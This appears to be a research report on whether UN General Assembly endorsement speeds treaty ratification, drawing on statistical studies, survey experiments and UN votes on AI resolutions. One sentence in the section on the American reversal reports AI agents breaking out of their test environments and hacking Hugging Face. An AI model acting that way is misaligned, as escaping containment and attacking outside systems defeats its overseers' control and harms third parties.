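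States also consider how much a treaty would require of them. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Such treaties are easy to join, so membership is weak evidence of how far governments would go for the cause. But light obligations do not guarantee many parties. The chemical convention has the most intrusive inspections in the table and also the most parties, partly because staying out restricts a country's chemical trade. Bennett found that governments which join a treaty after it has taken effect may do so for diplomatic, economic or reputational benefits as well as for security. Several of the treaties with the lightest obligations offer few of these benefits.

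Growth in the number of states complicates comparisons over time. The UN had about 110 members when the limited test ban opened and has 193 today, so 99 ratifications in 1968 represented a larger share of states than 103 did in 2018. Some states also became parties without making a fresh decision to accept a treaty's terms. The Dutch list for the Non-Proliferation Treaty marks 19 parties as successors, meaning that they took over a commitment made by a former ruler or a dissolved federation. Older treaties had more opportunities to gain parties in this way, whether or not the Assembly had approved them.

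Finally, selection affects both groups of treaties. The consensus rule in Geneva had already filtered the texts that reached the Assembly, which makes endorsement look more effective than it was. Outside the Assembly, the governments behind the landmine and cluster munition bans chose subjects on which they could expect many signatures, and proposals that attracted no interest never became treaties, so they do not appear in the table. The successes without endorsement may therefore be as unrepresentative as those with it.

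No pair of treaties in the table differs only in endorsement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty come closest, since the same three nuclear powers sponsored both within five years and offered them to largely the same governments. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the Assembly did not endorse, took a year less to reach 40 ratifications. But it required non-nuclear states to give up only tests that few of them could carry out, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty required them to renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. That difference could explain the whole delay, and it could also hide a benefit from endorsement.

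## Statistical studies of which states ratify

Comparing twelve treaties cannot show what endorsement adds, because the treaties differ in too many other ways. Most statistical studies of nuclear treaties instead examine why some states joined a particular treaty, or a family of similar treaties, sooner than others, which holds the text and its sponsors roughly constant. These studies find that states with hostile neighbours tend to join late, that states under a superpower's protection tend to join early, and that neighbours tend to join together. None of them estimates the effect of a General Assembly endorsement. A study of a single treaty could not do so, because the treaty's endorsement status is the same for every state.

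### How a hazard model works

Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the dates on which states joined are more informative than the list of members. To analyze these dates, a researcher builds a table with one row per state per year, up to the year the state ratifies. Each row records whether the state ratified that year and its circumstances at the time, such as alliances, disputes and income. States that never ratify stay in the table to the end, so they still provide evidence about what keeps states out.

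The hazard is, roughly, the chance that a state still outside the treaty at the start of a year will ratify during it. A common way to estimate it is the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that all states share and that can change over time. Each x is one of a state's circumstances, and each b is the weight that best fits the dates on which states joined. A weight of −0.53, for example, multiplies the yearly chance by exp(−0.53), or 0.59, a fall of 41 percent.

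Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, applied this model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty up to 2002, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. The 157 countries in his largest sample spent a combined 1,246 years outside the treaty, and 151 of them ratified, or about 12 ratifications for every 100 years outside. The table applies his estimates to an imaginary state whose chance of ratifying would otherwise be 12 percent a year, and assumes nothing changes for five years.

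| Circumstance | Effect on yearly chance | Yearly chance | Chance of joining within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | – | 12% | 47% |
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% | 7% | 31% |
| Superpower promise of defence | +71% | 21% | 68% |
| Both rivalry and promise | About 0 | 12% | 47% |
| Income per person well above average | −35% | 8% | 33% |
| Population well above average | −23% | 9% | 38% |
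| Year between 1991 and 2002 | +131% | 28% | 80% |

"Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean.

### Threats, protection and pressure

*Leaders and Laggards*, a 2004 working paper by Way and Sasikumar, already included security in its explanation. According to O'Mahoney's *The smiling Buddha effect* (2020), they considered combinations of motives. For instance, a defence pact might matter more to a state in a dangerous region, and industrial development more to a state with high energy needs. O'Mahoney's summary does not mention Assembly votes or states' participation in the drafting.

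Verdier offers a theory of why protection matters. A treaty gives every state the same terms, and terms generous enough to win over the most reluctant states would give all the others more than they needed to join. The superpowers therefore kept the general terms modest, made separate deals with states that needed more, and gave up on the few that demanded too much. He puts Mexico, Senegal and Morocco among the states for which the treaty alone was enough, South Korea and Taiwan among those that needed promises or threats, and India among those the superpowers gave up on.

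His estimates fit this theory well. A promise of defence almost exactly cancelled the effect of a rivalry, which he defines as at least six militarised disputes between the same two states over twenty years. Rich and populous countries, which could more easily afford nuclear weapons, joined later. American aid had only a small effect, which appeared only when he dropped his measure of democracy, perhaps because democracies received more of the aid. If the theory is right, an Assembly endorsement would be one more part of the general offer. It could persuade a state with little to lose, but would not replace a security guarantee.

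The results are less solid than they look in the table. In Verdier's first version of the model, neither hostility with neighbours nor superpower protection had a statistically clear effect. Both effects appeared only after he added a variable for members of the Rio Pact, the inter-American defence treaty of 1947. Other things equal, those states were 57 percent less likely to ratify in a given year, which he could not readily explain. Some of them may have felt less need for the worldwide treaty because Latin America had its own nuclear-weapon-free zone.

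He also found that the yearly chance of ratifying was about half as high from 1977 to 1991 as in the years before and after. He attributes the drop to a breakdown in cooperation among the countries that exported nuclear fuel and technology, which reduced the disadvantages of staying outside the treaty. But a variable that marks a span of years also reflects the effects of other events in that period, and the recovery after 1991 coincided with the end of the Cold War and South Africa's disarmament.

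The archives show pressure to ratify that the model leaves out. O'Mahoney shows that American policy changed a great deal, whereas Verdier saw no reason to think that the superpowers' interest in stopping proliferation had changed over time. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to press other governments to ratify. After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, the United States led Italy and Japan to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel depended on ratification. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on it. Italy, Japan and South Korea had all ratified by June 1976.

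O'Mahoney does not claim that this pressure was the only cause, and Italy was also waiting for Euratom's inspection agreement. But Canada had no nuclear weapons and was not a superpower, so data on American and Soviet guarantees would not include its threats. These three governments had still not ratified the treaty at the time of the Indian test, six years after the Assembly commended it.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers colluded to coerce some states into the treaty, and that this was feasible only because most others complied voluntarily. They tested this on data about how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply, not on when other states ratified. The study supports the sceptics' view that power mattered, but does not rule out a role for the Assembly among the states that needed no coercion.

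### Neighbours, regimes and trade

A state may also join because its neighbours have. In Verdier's largest sample, a state whose neighbours had all ratified was about 50 percent more likely to ratify in a given year than one whose neighbours had all stayed out, although the estimate is imprecise. The number of parties worldwide had no clear positive effect, which Verdier takes as evidence against the idea that states wished to conform. This evidence is weak because the worldwide total in any year is the same for every state, and the model's baseline already accounts for much of what all states share.

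Regional influence also appears in research on the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. *Why Do States Commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (2023) sorts 197 states into 14 regional groups. It measures the pressure on each state as the share of other states in its group that had signed or acceded before the treaty took effect in January 2021. Jamaica scores 0.75 because nine of its twelve partners in the Caribbean Community had done so. States under more regional pressure were significantly more likely to commit to the treaty. The pressure worked only on states that had already accepted other limits on nuclear weapons and did not rely on such weapons for their security, so it had little effect on nuclear-armed states or their allies.

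However, neighbours may act alike without influencing one another. Caribbean states have no nuclear weapons, belong to the same nuclear-weapon-free zone and face similar threats, so they might all have joined independently. The measure is also partly circular, since Jamaica's signature raises its partners' pressure scores and their signatures raise Jamaica's.

In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li used a hazard-type analysis to study ratification by all 109 states eligible to join a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone. States involved in military conflicts or with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. States that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to, perhaps because the nuclear powers are asked to promise not to attack members of these zones with nuclear weapons. The influences they report do not include Assembly votes.

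The type of government seems to matter less. Verdier found no clear difference between democracies and other states in how soon they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he did not include legislative hurdles, and a democracy score is a poor measure of them. The United States and Britain both count as democracies, but a British government with a majority in Parliament does not need a two-thirds vote like the one required in the US Senate. Leaving out such hurdles could make a slow procedure look like reluctance.

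Economic and political ties may influence ratification across many subjects. Lupu (2016), in *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, found that trade was the clearest and most consistent predictor of states' preferences among treaties open to all. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in research presented at the Belfer Center, found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted more further nuclear agreements if they were closer to the American-led order. Either tie could make endorsement falsely appear to increase ratification, because trading partners and allies may also vote alike in the Assembly.

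### Selection bias

States tend to join treaties they already intend to keep, so comparing members with non-members as if membership were random leads to an error called selection bias. Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join a ban. The other 20 are interested and stay out, and ten of them build weapons. Half of the non-members and none of the members then have nuclear weapons, even though the treaty has not changed any state's behaviour.

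A well-known dispute over this problem concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had made the promise tended to keep it, and she took this as evidence that the promise constrained them. Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that the promise mainly separated governments already inclined to comply from the rest.

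Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract states that already intend to comply and change how states behave. They used matching, which compares each state that joined with a similar one that did not, and still found that joining affected behavior. Matching cannot account for differences that researchers can't observe, such as a government's private intentions.

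Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to approximate those intentions by inferring each state's preferences from the treaties it had and had not joined. He then matched states with similar preferences. Kaplow (2015) developed a similar measure for nuclear policy alone, reasoning that a state's choices across several agreements reveal more about it than its decision to join one.

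These methods have not settled whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Fuhrmann and Lupu took states' preferences into account in a 2016 study and concluded that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But in their summary of 13 earlier quantitative studies, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies reproduces in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few states remain outside the treaty, and they are unusual, so there are few suitable states to compare members with.

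The same bias affects research on endorsement, both in which texts reach the Assembly and in which governments vote for them.

### What data would isolate endorsement

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts existing explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics. He concludes that researchers still need to work out which are right. General Assembly endorsement could act through norms or pressure, but researchers can't separate its effect from that of other sources of norms or pressure without measuring endorsement itself.

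A direct test of whether the Assembly's endorsement affects ratification would have to compare many treaties. A dataset covering 190 states, 12 treaties and 20 years would have 45,600 rows, but only 12 observations of whether the Assembly approved a text beforehand. A researcher would need dozens more treaties, probably including some on trade, the environment and human rights. For each, the researcher would have to record what the Assembly did and when, who drafted and sponsored the text, how demanding its obligations were, and what rule governed its entry into force.

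Individual votes are easier to study because they differ between states within one treaty. Verdier did not include them, or any measure of UN sponsorship or participation in the negotiations. *Why Do States Commit* counts votes for the 2017 treaty, but as the weakest form of commitment rather than as a possible cause of ratification. By its count, 40 of the states that voted for the text, about a third, had neither signed nor ratified it.

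A better test would include each state's vote, for example in the 1968 roll call, as a variable in a hazard model of ratification. It would compare states with similar threats, alliances and ratification procedures, and control for general political alignment using their votes on unrelated subjects. If yes-voters still joined sooner, it could be because their governments already favoured that particular treaty, which would explain both the vote and the early ratification. The result would therefore only set an upper limit on the effect of voting itself.

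The effect of having a seat in the negotiations may be easier to test. Eight states, including Japan, Argentina and Pakistan, joined the Geneva negotiating body in 1969, after the nuclear treaty was finished and before serious work began on the biological one. If taking part in negotiations makes states ratify sooner, these eight should have ratified the biological convention sooner, relative to similar states outside the body, than they had the nuclear treaty. Eight states is a very small sample, and they were not chosen at random, but the membership lists and ratification dates needed for the test already exist.

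## Experiments and surveys on United Nations approval

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without the General Assembly's 1968 endorsement, but they can tell some people that an international body approved of a policy and tell others that it did not. In these experiments, approval often raises public support, in some cases by more than 30 percentage points for an American military intervention. The experiments provide much less evidence about ratification, and most concern the Security Council or NATO rather than the Assembly. A 2025 study of a real Assembly resolution found no effect on average opinion.

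### How the experiments work

In a typical survey experiment, each respondent reads a short description of a policy. A computer decides at random whether the description mentions that an international body has approved the policy. The two groups should therefore be alike in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their support should come from the mention of approval. If 55 percent of those who read about the approval support the policy and 45 percent of the others do, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. With 500 people in each group, chance could move that figure by about 6 points either way.

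Studies of ratification suffer from selection bias because governments choose which treaties to support. Survey experiments avoid this bias because respondents do not choose what they read. However, everyone assigned to hear about the approval does hear about it, which rarely happens outside a survey. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. A policy that the Security Council approved will look better beside one that it rejected than beside one that it never discussed. The Assembly had not rejected the treaties that opened without its endorsement, so experiments that compare approval with rejection probably exaggerate what endorsement could add.

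### Approval of the use of force

Most of this research is about American support for war. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) asked about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. Approval by an international institution raised support among people who valued that institution and among people who lacked confidence in the president, for whom it served as a second opinion. Tingley and Tomz (2012) also found that Americans were more willing to support force if the Security Council had approved it.

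Grieco and colleagues varied NATO's approval and the Security Council's together, so they could not tell which mattered. Chu separated them in *Social Cues* (2025), using surveys in the United States from 2015 to 2017. Respondents read an invented news article about a country where armed groups had killed thousands of civilians, then said whether they supported sending American forces. Chu varied which organisations approved. He also ran a similar experiment in Egypt, adding the Arab League to the organisations.

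| Study | Respondents | What changed | Effect on support for force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grieco and colleagues, United States | National telephone sample | NATO and the Security Council approve together | Up 24 to 27 points |
| Chu, United States | 1,000 | NATO approves instead of both opposing | Up 26.4 points |
| Same survey | 1,000 | The Security Council joins NATO in approving | Up 4.3 points, not statistically significant |
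| Chu, United States | 408 | NATO approves, whatever the Council does | Up 15.7 points |
| Same survey | 408 | The Council approves, whatever NATO does | Up 6 points |
| Chu, United States | 598 | NATO, with member countries named, approves instead of opposing | Up 32.8 points |
| Chu, Egypt | 1,839 | The Arab League approves | Up almost 6 points |
| Same survey | 1,839 | The Council or NATO approves | No significant change |

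Chu concludes that people respond to approval from a group they identify with, such as fellow democracies for Americans or fellow Arab states for Egyptians. Legal authority seemed to matter less. Fewer than a quarter of his 1,000 American respondents correctly identified the Security Council as the only listed body that can authorise force, and those who did still responded to NATO's approval.

If Chu is right, the Assembly is poorly suited to persuading the public in member states, because it includes every kind of government and few people would think of it as their own group. A regional body such as the African Union might be more persuasive, which would fit the statistical finding that states tend to join treaties when their neighbours do.

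But the Security Council's approval may still matter. His sample of 1,000 people, split among three scenarios, was too small to rule out an effect of several points, and in the survey of 408 people the Council's approval did raise support. Experiments in Brazil, China and the Netherlands have also found that UN approval made people more willing to support force.

### Unanimity and fairness

The Security Council can pass a resolution with nine votes and no veto, but sponsors usually try to win all fifteen votes. Mikulaschek (2017), in *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, tested whether unanimity increases American public support for intervention. A national sample read about one country invading its neighbour, and about a genocide in another country that had killed more than 13,000 civilians. Support for American intervention was six to ten points higher when the Council had approved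 it unanimously than when some members had dissented. People were also less likely to blame their own government for later difficulties if the vote had been unanimous. The effect came from the large majority who trusted the Council at least a little.

The pattern also appears outside military policy. Mikulaschek (2021) found that European Union decisions raised German and Austrian support for pandemic recovery aid and for sharing out refugees by 3 to 7 points. The effect was much larger among people who trusted the EU, and unanimous decisions raised support more than divided ones.

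If Assembly votes worked in the same way, the near-unanimous vote for the Biological Weapons Convention should have helped it more than the divided 1968 vote helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any such advantage was too small to make states ratify the convention faster than they had ratified the treaty.

How an institution makes decisions may also matter. In a four-country survey experiment published in 2019, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg found that people judged the legitimacy of international organisations by both their procedures and their results. *At What Cost?* reports an American experiment in which liberals disliked US dominance of international bodies because it made those bodies seem less fair. People who learn that two or three powerful governments wrote a treaty might react similarly, even if the Assembly later approved the text.

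Holding a seat in an institution may improve the public's opinion of it. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024), in *A Seat at the Table*, found that public approval of the United Nations rose by about 4 percent while a country served on the Security Council. This gives some support to the idea that states value a say in decisions. But a Council seat also brings prestige and news coverage, which could also explain the rise, and a better opinion of the UN does not necessarily mean more support for a particular treaty.

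### Support for treaties and international rules

The United Nations can influence opinion on subjects other than war. Greenhill (2020), in *How can international organizations shape public opinion?*, asked Americans about an international programme to reduce deforestation and about resettling Syrian refugees. UN endorsement affected their views more than endorsement by organisations known for technical expertise or by prominent campaign groups. This result is somewhat encouraging for Assembly endorsement of a technical treaty, but Greenhill tested recommendations from UN agencies, not votes by member states.

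People may respond more to a legal duty than to what other countries think. *Public Preferences for International Law* describes a survey experiment in Japan on four practices that conflict with international law, including whaling and capital punishment. Information about Japan's legal obligations affected opinion more than information about common practice around the world. An Assembly endorsement is closer to information about common practice, because it shows what most governments approve of without creating a duty to join.

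Cope and Crabtree (2020) found that reminding people in Turkey of their government's responsibilities under the Refugee Convention made them less willing to accept refugees. The study interviewed 1,335 people face to face in September 2017. Turkey was then hosting more refugees than any other country, so the reaction might be weaker for a treaty that asked less of the public.

In one experiment about a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons, praise from other countries made people more supportive of joining, but shaming did not. An Assembly resolution that welcomes new parties might therefore win more public support for joining than one that criticises holdouts.

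Opposition from a person's own government can work against such encouragement. In an experiment published in 2022, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons showed 1,219 Americans messages against the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, some taken from official American rhetoric and others describing opposition among social groups. Both kinds reduced support for the treaty. According to *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (Daarstad, Park and Balogh, 2023), official criticisms about security and institutions were especially effective, but they did not seem to change people's broader views of nuclear weapons.

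Replying to that comment in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons emphasise that the messages worked even though most Americans favour eliminating nuclear weapons. The experiment varied only the messages against the treaty, so it cannot show whether news of the Assembly's support would have offset the criticism. But it suggests that a government that opposes a treaty can weaken public pressure to join it.

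The same may be true of a treaty that a government leaves. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports that Republican support for the Paris Agreement on climate change was 9.3 points lower in February 2025 than before the American withdrawal. Other events may have contributed to this drop, but it is larger than the effect of Security Council approval in either American survey in which Chu measured it.

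### An Assembly resolution in the news

In *How media coverage shapes the effect of IOs on public attitudes*, Mikulaschek and Parizek (2025) examined a real General Assembly vote. They describe their work as the first analysis of how an Assembly resolution affected public opinion. On 12 October 2022, while Gallup was conducting its World Poll, the Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to condemn Russia's attempt to annex four Ukrainian provinces. The vote did not affect when Gallup interviewed each person, so people who answered just after it should have been similar to people in the same country who answered just before.

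Mikulaschek and Parizek used 15,319 interviews from 49 countries and territories, all conducted within ten days of the vote. Approval of Russia's leadership was 43.9 percent before the resolution and 44.5 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

After the vote, a rise of about 4 percentage points in the share of news articles mentioning the UN was associated with a 5.2-point fall in approval of Russia's leaders. Similar coverage before the vote had no clear effect, and neither did later coverage that mentioned countries that had not supported the resolution. Only 3.7 percent of articles in the period mentioned the UN, and the researchers think this low visibility explains why average opinion did not change.

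The finding about average opinion is better supported than the one about news coverage. Interview dates were effectively random, but the amount of UN coverage was not, and days with more of it may also have had other news about the war. The study also tested a hard case, since the Assembly had already passed three resolutions against Russia's invasion that year and many people had probably made up their minds.

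People usually know less about a new weapons treaty than about a major war, so an endorsement might change their opinion of the treaty more. But the vote would probably get less coverage. If Assembly approval raised support by 5 percentage points among those who heard of it, and one person in ten did, national support would rise by only half a point.

### Legislators and officials

Governments and legislatures ratify treaties, and their members may respond differently from the public. Chu had the polling firm YouGov survey a representative sample of 103 British members of parliament in March and April 2023. The survey described one situation in which only the Security Council had approved an intervention and another in which only NATO had, and asked in which "would you personally be more likely to support humanitarian intervention". Forty-seven percent chose the situation with NATO's approval,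 21 percent chose the one with the Security Council's, and the rest did not know.

This was a survey question about the use of force, not an experiment, and it gave the MPs no option to say that neither approval would matter. Still, they preferred NATO's approval even though Britain has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council. This suggests that politicians, like the public, may care more about which governments approve than about whether the approval comes from the United Nations.

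Officials may be more receptive to international organisations than the public is. Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen surveyed elites and citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, and reported in 2022 that elites on average considered these organisations more legitimate than citizens did. But officials also know how governments win votes. An official can trust the UN and still learn little from an endorsement if they think, as some of Bennett's interviewees did, that Assembly votes only reflect existing opinion.

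### How large an effect the evidence allows

Experiments that isolate the Security Council's approval, or its unanimity, have found effects on public support for using force ranging from no clear change to about ten points. The larger effects, of up to about 33 points, all involve approval by NATO. In the study of the 2022 General Assembly resolution, the estimated average effect on public opinion was close to zero. These figures cannot be used to estimate how many states would ratify a treaty or how soon, because the researchers did not measure governments' decisions.

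Averages also do not show whose minds change. Approval by an international body mostly persuades people who already trust it, and a government may need support from others. In the United States, for example, the senators still undecided about a treaty may be among those who trust the United Nations least. The same endorsement could be more useful in a country where most legislators trust the UN.

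None of these experiments concerned an agreement on AI. A poll that found wide support for such an agreement would not show whether Assembly approval made people more willing to accept a text written by a few governments. To find out, researchers could describe the same draft and drafters to everyone, then tell each participant, at random, that the Assembly had approved it almost unanimously, approved it over the objections of major powers, or not considered it. They would learn most by including legislators and treaty officials from countries outside the drafting group, since those countries would have to decide whether to join.

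## How states have voted on and joined AI instruments so far

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one sponsored by the United States and the other by China. The United States then turned against a UN role in governing AI, and its allies outvoted it in February 2026. That November, one of the Assembly's committees split 79 to 57 over a Russian draft that required very little of states, and the allies joined the United States in opposing it. None of these texts was a treaty, and the AI agreements that states can join come from outside the United Nations.

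### From consensus to recorded votes

The American text, resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, encouraged safe, secure and trustworthy AI. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The Chinese text, resolution 78/311 of 1 July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States supported it. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that 140 countries backed the Chinese resolution, roughly the number of co-sponsors. Both resolutions left out military uses and set no specific duties, so governments could easily accept them.

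In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on technology from September 2024, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, again without a vote. The panel would have 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark welcomed the consensus on behalf of the European Union. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, said the group had been flexible but still wanted a real part in making the rules.

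Military AI was more divisive. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on it by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. A year later it adopted another by 167 to 5, with the United States among those against. The second resolution only arranged informal talks in Geneva.

The Assembly was more divided over resolution 80/23, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but China, India and Pakistan, voted against it, according to the roll call in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably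 objected less to the principle than to the Assembly making demands about their command systems or to the link with disarmament.

| Date | Subject | Yes–no–abstain | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI (American draft) | No vote | – |
| July 2024 | Help for developing countries (Chinese draft) | No vote | – |
| December 2024 | Military AI | 159–2–5 | North Korea, Russia |
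| August 2025 | Terms of the scientific panel and global dialogue | No vote | – |
| December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States |
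| November 2026 (committee) | Panel and dialogue (Russian draft) | 79–57–42 or 47 | Mostly Western states and their allies |

### The American reversal

The United States changed its position after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly voted on the 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had chosen for the panel. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and ...", according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

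Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the panel. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian. About 70 members did not vote, but the 117 in favour were still a majority of all members.

The American vote did not stop the panel, which has two American members. In September the panel published a brief on a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Assembly could create the panel by majority vote because no state had to ratify anything, but it could not impose limits on American AI companies that way.

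### The Russian draft of November 2026

On 24 November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft supporting the same panel and dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

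The Russian news site Nakanune reported that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the 79 states in favour. Russian outlets counted 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. It gives the same number for a trade resolution the committee also approved, so the figure for the AI draft may be an error. The difference does not affect the result because abstentions do not count. Every member state sits on the committee, so the plenary vote due in December should be similar unless governments change their positions.

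Fifty-seven states therefore opposed a text supporting the panel, when only two had opposed the panel's membership nine months earlier. Their stated reasons had little to do with the panel itself:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had taken place.
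- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Britain said that the vote showed the text lacked consensus.

Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology with developing countries.

Franck's theory could explain the result, since it predicts that governments will hesitate over terms they like if the sponsor ignores the usual procedure. But many Western governments would have been wary of any text sponsored by Russia, Belarus and North Korea while Russia was at war with Ukraine. This vote isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, because the draft had both a disputed procedure and unwelcome sponsors.

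Some governments outside the Western bloc had doubts too. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second global dialogue. Its complaint suggests that a formal right to participate may not satisfy a small government that cannot afford to use it.

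### What governments wanted in 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

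Michael Kratsios, the American representative, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for ...", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. Kratsios accepted international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance. He had taken the same position at the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and in India in February 2026, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. This is therefore settled policy for the administration, though it is the opposite of what the United States sponsored in 2024.

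China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that developing countries should have a stronger voice and called for a broadly agreed global framework, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported. He criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, an apparent reference to the United States and its partners. He said humans must always make the final decision when armed forces use AI. In Xinhua's account he did not propose binding limits on the most advanced models, so China's support for a UN role does not show that it would accept such limits.

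Other governments have asked for more than either of the leading AI powers has offered. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release frontier models, the most advanced ones, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to report serious incidents to one another. It urges UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

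The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the call as a demand for "binding safety measures". The call itself is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Eleven of the countries are European, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the 20. The call remained open to other governments.

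Norway, Canada and Australia support the call but opposed the Russian draft two months later, so they evidently did not object to UN involvement as such. A count of votes for the Russian draft would group them with the United States, although they want the kind of institution that the United States rejects.

In a further declaration in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

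The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios and Reuters reported. Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it an AI dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation describes the arrangement as a narrow deal on incidents. It sets no limits on either country's AI and does not involve the Assembly. But the nuclear and biological treaties also depended on talks between the two leading powers, so this channel may matter more to a future treaty than any of the recorded votes.

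### Autonomous weapons and the choice of forum

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. In 1996, Canada gave up on the same forum and invited states to negotiate the Mine Ban Treaty elsewhere.

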